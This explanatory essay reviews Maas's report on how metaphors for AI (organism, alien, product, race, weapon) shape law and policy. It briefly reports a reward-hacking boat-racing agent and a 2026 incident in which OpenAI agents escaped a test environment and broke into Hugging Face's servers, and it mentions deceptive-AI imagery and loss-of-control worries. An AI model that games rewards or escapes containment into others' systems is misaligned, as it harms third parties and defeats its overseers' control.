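If AI is like an organism, researchers can study it as biologists study living things, by asking how its behavior develops and what function it serves. Comparing AI to an animal raises questions about its legal status, because animals act on their own but lack the full abilities of a person. The law might protect AI systems from abuse, either for their own sake or because people who abuse them might become crueler to one another. It would also have to settle who is responsible for the damage AI systems do.

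If AI is like an alien, it is harder to understand and may be deceptive. Maas's example is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. A popular cartoon shows it wearing a smiley-face mask, which stands for a chatbot's friendly manner. If AI is humanity's successor, it would take our place, which raises the question of whether humans should resist.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines several of these ideas. It describes human-like AI as an intelligent, conscious lifeform of a kind people have not dealt with since the Neanderthals died out. The comparison suggests that people could wrong such a being, and it also recalls that humans survived their contact with Neanderthals while the Neanderthals did not. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a similar remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that less intelligent things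 do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

These concerns lead to conflicting policies. Someone who fears losing control will want people to be able to retrain or shut down any AI system at will, while someone who thinks an AI system may deserve protection will want limits on that power. Both may overlook how little AI development resembles evolution. Calling AI a species makes it easy to forget that companies decide what to train a system to do, how many copies to run and when to withdraw it.

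International lawyers have a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human approval for each strike. According to Maas, lawyers have compared them to weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and each comparison has very different consequences for their legality. He does not explain these consequences, but the general rules of the law of war suggest what they would be for, say, an autonomous drone.

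Who has which duties in the same drone strike depends on what the drone is compared to. If it is a weapon, states have to ask whether their forces can direct it at military targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and the people who use it are responsible for what it does. If it is a combatant, the duty to spare civilians falls on the drone itself, which a court can hardly punish. The comparison with child soldiers suggests a ban, since states may not recruit young children, though that rule exists largely to protect the children, and a drone doesn't need such protection. If the drone is like an animal, few specific rules apply, because the law of war barely covers animals in combat.

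### Metaphors since 2023

People have coined many new metaphors for AI since Maas compiled his atlas. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, compares a list from August 2024 with one from 2025 and finds a change from wonder to criticism. Metaphors for chatbots went from crystal balls, oracles and digital assistants to funhouse mirrors and Ouija boards. The Macquarie Dictionary also chose "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content, as its 2025 word of the year. But the first list came from public discussion, including much marketing, and the second mostly from academic papers. Academics are usually more critical than advertisers, so public opinion may have changed less than the difference between the lists implies.

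Several of the new metaphors fit the atlas. The funhouse mirror belongs with "mirror to humanity", and slop with "societal pollutant". "Theft-tech", for technology built on stolen knowledge, is harder to place. The nearest row, "hidden human labor", covers workers behind the scenes of AI development but not writers and artists whose work ends up in the training data. This gap is notable given the many copyright lawsuits. AI as an interactive library, a newer and more hopeful comparison, has no obvious row either.

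"AI as normal technology" could fit in two rows of the atlas. Narayanan and Kapoor mean something like electricity, but the phrase could also describe AI as ordinary IT, which suggests business as usual. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls the phrase worthy of a bumper sticker and expects people to misinterpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have already had to explain, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

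The atlas also has no row for a race, although Wright and many others describe AI this way. Races appear only as a concern under nuclear weapons, probably because a race is a metaphor for *developing* AI, while Maas collected descriptions of AI itself. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, starts from general political language and derives 49 frames from 685 metaphors in an existing database and 82 earlier studies. This method can also show which frames are missing from a debate. Stone uses the race as an example of a metaphor that emphasizes speed and draws attention away from safety. People who disagree about whether AI is more like a bomb or a power grid can still agree that they are in a race, and then any rule that slows them down seems to put them at risk of losing.

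## How do analogies mislead, and what does the report recommend?

Maas warns against "unreflexive" analogies, which people adopt without asking what they leave out. People who settle on one metaphor may forget that others would have supported different rules. People who call AI development a race, for instance, may stop considering whether states could develop AI together.

An analogy can also miss an important trait of the technology or suggest one that it lacks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, shows that "stochastic parrot" misses how much a language model's abilities can improve when its predictions improve only slightly. The metaphor is accurate in that developers train these models to predict the next word. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the correct next word or word fragment a typical probability of about 18%, compared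 with 14% for a version less than a tenth of its size. But it got 94% of three-digit subtractions right, while the smaller version got 9%.

The word "hallucination" suggests a trait that may not exist. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects that it makes a chatbot's false statements sound like lapses in a mind that normally perceives the truth. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, but a regulator misled by the word might expect companies to find and fix a separate cause of the false ones.

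The third danger is that an analogy keeps people from understanding a technology on its own terms. Barak's history of the word "computer" illustrates this, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. From the 1700s, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers eventually replaced these people, but that was a tiny part of the machines' effect on work. Someone in 1950 who saw the machine only as a substitute for human computers could have predicted those job losses but would have missed almost all of its other effects.

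### Should developers release risky models?

One of Maas's examples is the debate over whether developers should publish AI systems that others could misuse. People who see AI as an open science argue that researchers should share new findings whatever the risks. Others compare AI to cybersecurity, where publishing a flaw can help defenders protect themselves. Both views are reasons not to restrict publication, but Maas thinks they may lead people to misjudge whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more.

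Publishing a software flaw has usually favored defenders because they can repair it. Once the company writes a patch and users install it, knowing about the flaw loses most of its use to an attacker. A model that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording is harder to defend against. After its release, a criminal can call parents in their daughter's voice and ask for money. Parents can also learn from the release that such calls are possible, but no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Families and banks have to change their habits, which takes much longer. Maas claims only that nobody can assume publication favors defenders, not that it always favors attackers.

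The cybersecurity comparison works better for models that find software flaws, since defenders can use them too. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. Someone who applied this practice to AI might want defenders to get a new model first. AI research really is a science, but "open science" misleads people who assume that sciences publish everything. Virologists, for example, have argued for years about whether to publish methods that make viruses more dangerous.

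### Why a precise definition is not enough

Legislators who define AI instead of comparing it to something else still frame the issue, Maas argues. He cites *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), which separates definitions that compare AI to human thought or behavior from more technical ones that describe a system that reasons correctly or achieves set goals. About two-thirds of the 86 AI researchers in one of its surveys preferred the technical kind, while 57% of the definitions in policy documents compared AI to humans.

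Krafft and colleagues worry that comparing AI to humans draws attention away from systems already in use to hypothetical future machines. In their other survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated license plate readers are AI, but earlier research found that city employees did not think of them that way. A city that regulated "AI" might therefore leave out a surveillance system its police already used.

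The evidence about policymakers is fairly weak. Of the 40 documents, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it, so the 57% is based on only about two dozen definitions. Charities and companies such as Microsoft wrote some of the documents, which therefore may not reflect what legislators think. The worry is also dated. Chatbots now write and converse much as people do, so a definition based on human abilities no longer applies mainly to hypothetical machines.

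A law that defines AI by comparing it to humans can also cover too much existing technology. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. It defined AI as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that the law's definition of an autonomous vehicle technically included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed one.

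Krafft and colleagues recommend the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. The EU later used a similar definition in its AI Act. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) finds that nearly every law or bill that defines AI borrows from one of four families of definitions. Borrowing saves work and makes laws more consistent, but it can also spread a mistake in one definition to many laws.

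### When a definition stops serving its purpose

A law often can't regulate its real target directly, so it regulates a proxy, something easier to identify. A speed limit is a proxy for safe driving. It works well enough, though some fast driving is safe and some slow driving is not. Governance misspecification occurs when a rule fails to achieve its purpose because its proxy was bad from the start or became bad later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from Maas's institute, takes the idea from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which they assumed would make it try to win. It drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

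American export controls on computers show how this happens in law. The government wanted to stop rival countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It used the number of operations a computer could theoretically perform per second, in millions (MTOPS), as a proxy for power. In 1991 it counted any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. But ordinary computers improved quickly, and foreign companies sold them too, so the limit increasingly hurt American sellers while doing little to keep powerful computers from rival countries. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996, 12,300 in 1999 and, after two more increases, 28,000 in August 2000.

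By then, raising the threshold could not solve the problem. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, described clusters of ordinary computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. A Chinese buyer needed a license for one 30,000 MTOPS machine but not for a collection of smaller ones that could do more together. The rule relied on an outdated picture of computing power as something inside a single machine.

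The government kept raising the limit, to 85,000 and then, in January 2002, to 190,000. This may have been too high. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies the president had cited was making the computers he expected to be widely available. The Defense Department had also concluded that clusters were less capable than single machines, although the State Department still thought clustering made effective control impossible. The old limit may therefore still have had some value, and updating a proxy quickly doesn't ensure that the new version is better. Regulators kept using MTOPS until 2006.

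The wording of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left a loophole. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit. Strictly speaking, they were never in orbit, yet they could approach the United States from space and avoid its early warning radar. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that explicitly named such missiles.

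A current example is the EU AI Act's definition of the "serious incidents" that companies have to report. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the models underlying them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, only one of the definition's four kinds of harm, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly cover this.

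### Five questions about a metaphor

Maas concludes that policymakers should improve how they choose and review analogies instead of looking for the correct one. He suggests starting with five groups of questions, which in paraphrase are:

1. Which metaphors does a discussion of AI rely on, which features do they focus on, and do those features matter in the way people suggest?
2. Which other metaphors could describe the same features?
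3. What does a metaphor emphasize, and does it describe that accurately?
4. What does it leave out, and what are the consequences?
5. What does it imply for regulation, including who can work together, which problems and solutions get attention, and which institutions have authority?

Maas doesn't work through an example. The one below, on "AI is a product", is this reference's own and reflects the law as of late 2026.

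The product metaphor draws attention to the company that makes and sells something and may have to pay if a defect hurts someone. This matters because the company can make a chatbot safer and the user usually can't. A Green member of the European Parliament used the comparison in October 2026, during a dispute about AI liability: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

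For the second question, the main alternatives are a service, speech and an employee. If a chatbot is a service, an injured person will usually have to prove that the company was careless. If its output is speech, the US Constitution may protect it, as Character Technologies argued in the case over a boy's suicide. If it is like an employee, the business that uses it might be liable for the chatbot's mistakes, as it is for its staff's.

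An EU directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 counts software as a product, so European courts won't need an analogy to decide whether it is one. In the United States, the question is still in dispute. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product.

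The metaphor is partly accurate. A charger does the same thing each time, and an engineer can test another of the same model. It is harder to say what counts as a defect in a chatbot, because it can answer the same question differently on different days. Its maker can also change it after the sale. The EU directive partly addresses these problems by keeping manufacturers responsible for defects that their updates cause.

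On the fourth question, Maas notes that the product frame leaves out risks during development and harms to fundamental rights that don't look like consumer harms. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test, and product liability normally begins when a company puts something on the market. A job applicant rejected by biased software has suffered no physical injury, and neither discrimination alone nor a purely financial loss supports a claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even without fault, but not for money the agent loses.

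Other laws cover some of these harms, but the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made many claims for them easier to prove. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a directive after the recent incidents with AI agents.

The product frame can unite parents and consumer groups with people who fear much larger harms from AI, because all of them want companies to pay for damage. It favors compensation and recalls and gives authority to courts and consumer agencies. It is less helpful against an agent that hacks a third party. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that American senators who want to address such cases have proposed both civil and criminal liability for makers and users.

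"Product" is therefore a good description of a chatbot that injures its user but a poor one of a model that causes damage during testing. A legislature could keep the product rule for injuries to users and write a separate rule for damage during testing.

### Would it be better to avoid analogies?

Some people who write about AI risk think arguments should rely on how AI systems work and on current trends instead of on analogies, because speakers pick analogies for effect. Someone who wants to warn about AI may compare it to a chimpanzee, which is charming as a baby but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. People also raise golden retrievers, though, and those usually turn out well. The chimpanzee comparison shows that careful upbringing can fail, but it gives no reason to think that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a retriever.

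One reply is that nobody can examine future systems yet, so even a "straightforward" extrapolation rests on intuitions about which trends will continue. This is true, but a forecast with dates and numbers can turn out wrong, whereas "AI is like a chimpanzee" is compatible with almost anything. A better reply is to pair each analogy with a rival and explain which is closer to AI and why. Answering Maas's second question requires much the same thing. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee would then have to mention the retriever, and the two sides could look for evidence that bears on the choice, such as whether a model that behaves well in training also behaves well in unfamiliar situations.

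Barak is less strict and uses metaphors in his own teaching, but he thinks no single one captures all of AI and would prefer people to say "this *aspect* of AI is like X". This habit is easy to adopt and would have improved the product debate, where the comparison suits some harms but not others.

Sinha wants to dismantle the "mythological language" around AI, and points to President Trump's proposal at the United Nations in September 2026 to call frontier AI "super intelligence". But Sinha's own description of a language model as a probabilistic "text-prediction engine" is close to Maas's "pattern-matcher", and it also emphasizes some features over others. It explains how a model produces text but little of what the model can do, the same weakness Barak found in "stochastic parrot". These critics are writing about AI analogies in general, not Maas's report, and their objections count more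 against careless use of analogies than against his advice.

### What the questions can settle, and who would ask them

The five questions can turn some disputes into factual ones. In the debate about releasing models, asking what the cybersecurity comparison leaves out raises the question of how fast defenders can fix a given weakness, which people can investigate. The five questions help less with the Florida lawsuits, because lawyers on both sides could agree on everything the word "product" emphasizes and leaves out, and still disagree about whether OpenAI or the victims should bear the cost of a crime.

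The five questions also don't require people to state their purpose, though Maas holds that a metaphor is only more or less suitable for a purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends adding a clause to the law that states the rule's purpose, so that courts and regulators can notice when a definition no longer serves it. The article also recommends regular reviews and faster updates. These proposals are more concrete than Maas's, though there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work.

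Maas addresses his advice to everyone who debates AI policy, but doesn't make any institution responsible for asking the questions. People are unlikely to ask them reliably on their own, since few of the students in the first crime experiment noticed that the metaphor had affected them. Lobbyists often choose a comparison for what it leaves out, so they have little reason to volunteer the answers. A legislative committee, unlike a court, may hear only one side's analogy.

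The questions would therefore be most useful before a definition becomes law, to the staff who draft bills and to agencies that have to explain a proposed rule. Even then, answering them could become a formality. American agencies already have to review many of their old rules, and they often do so only to meet the requirement.
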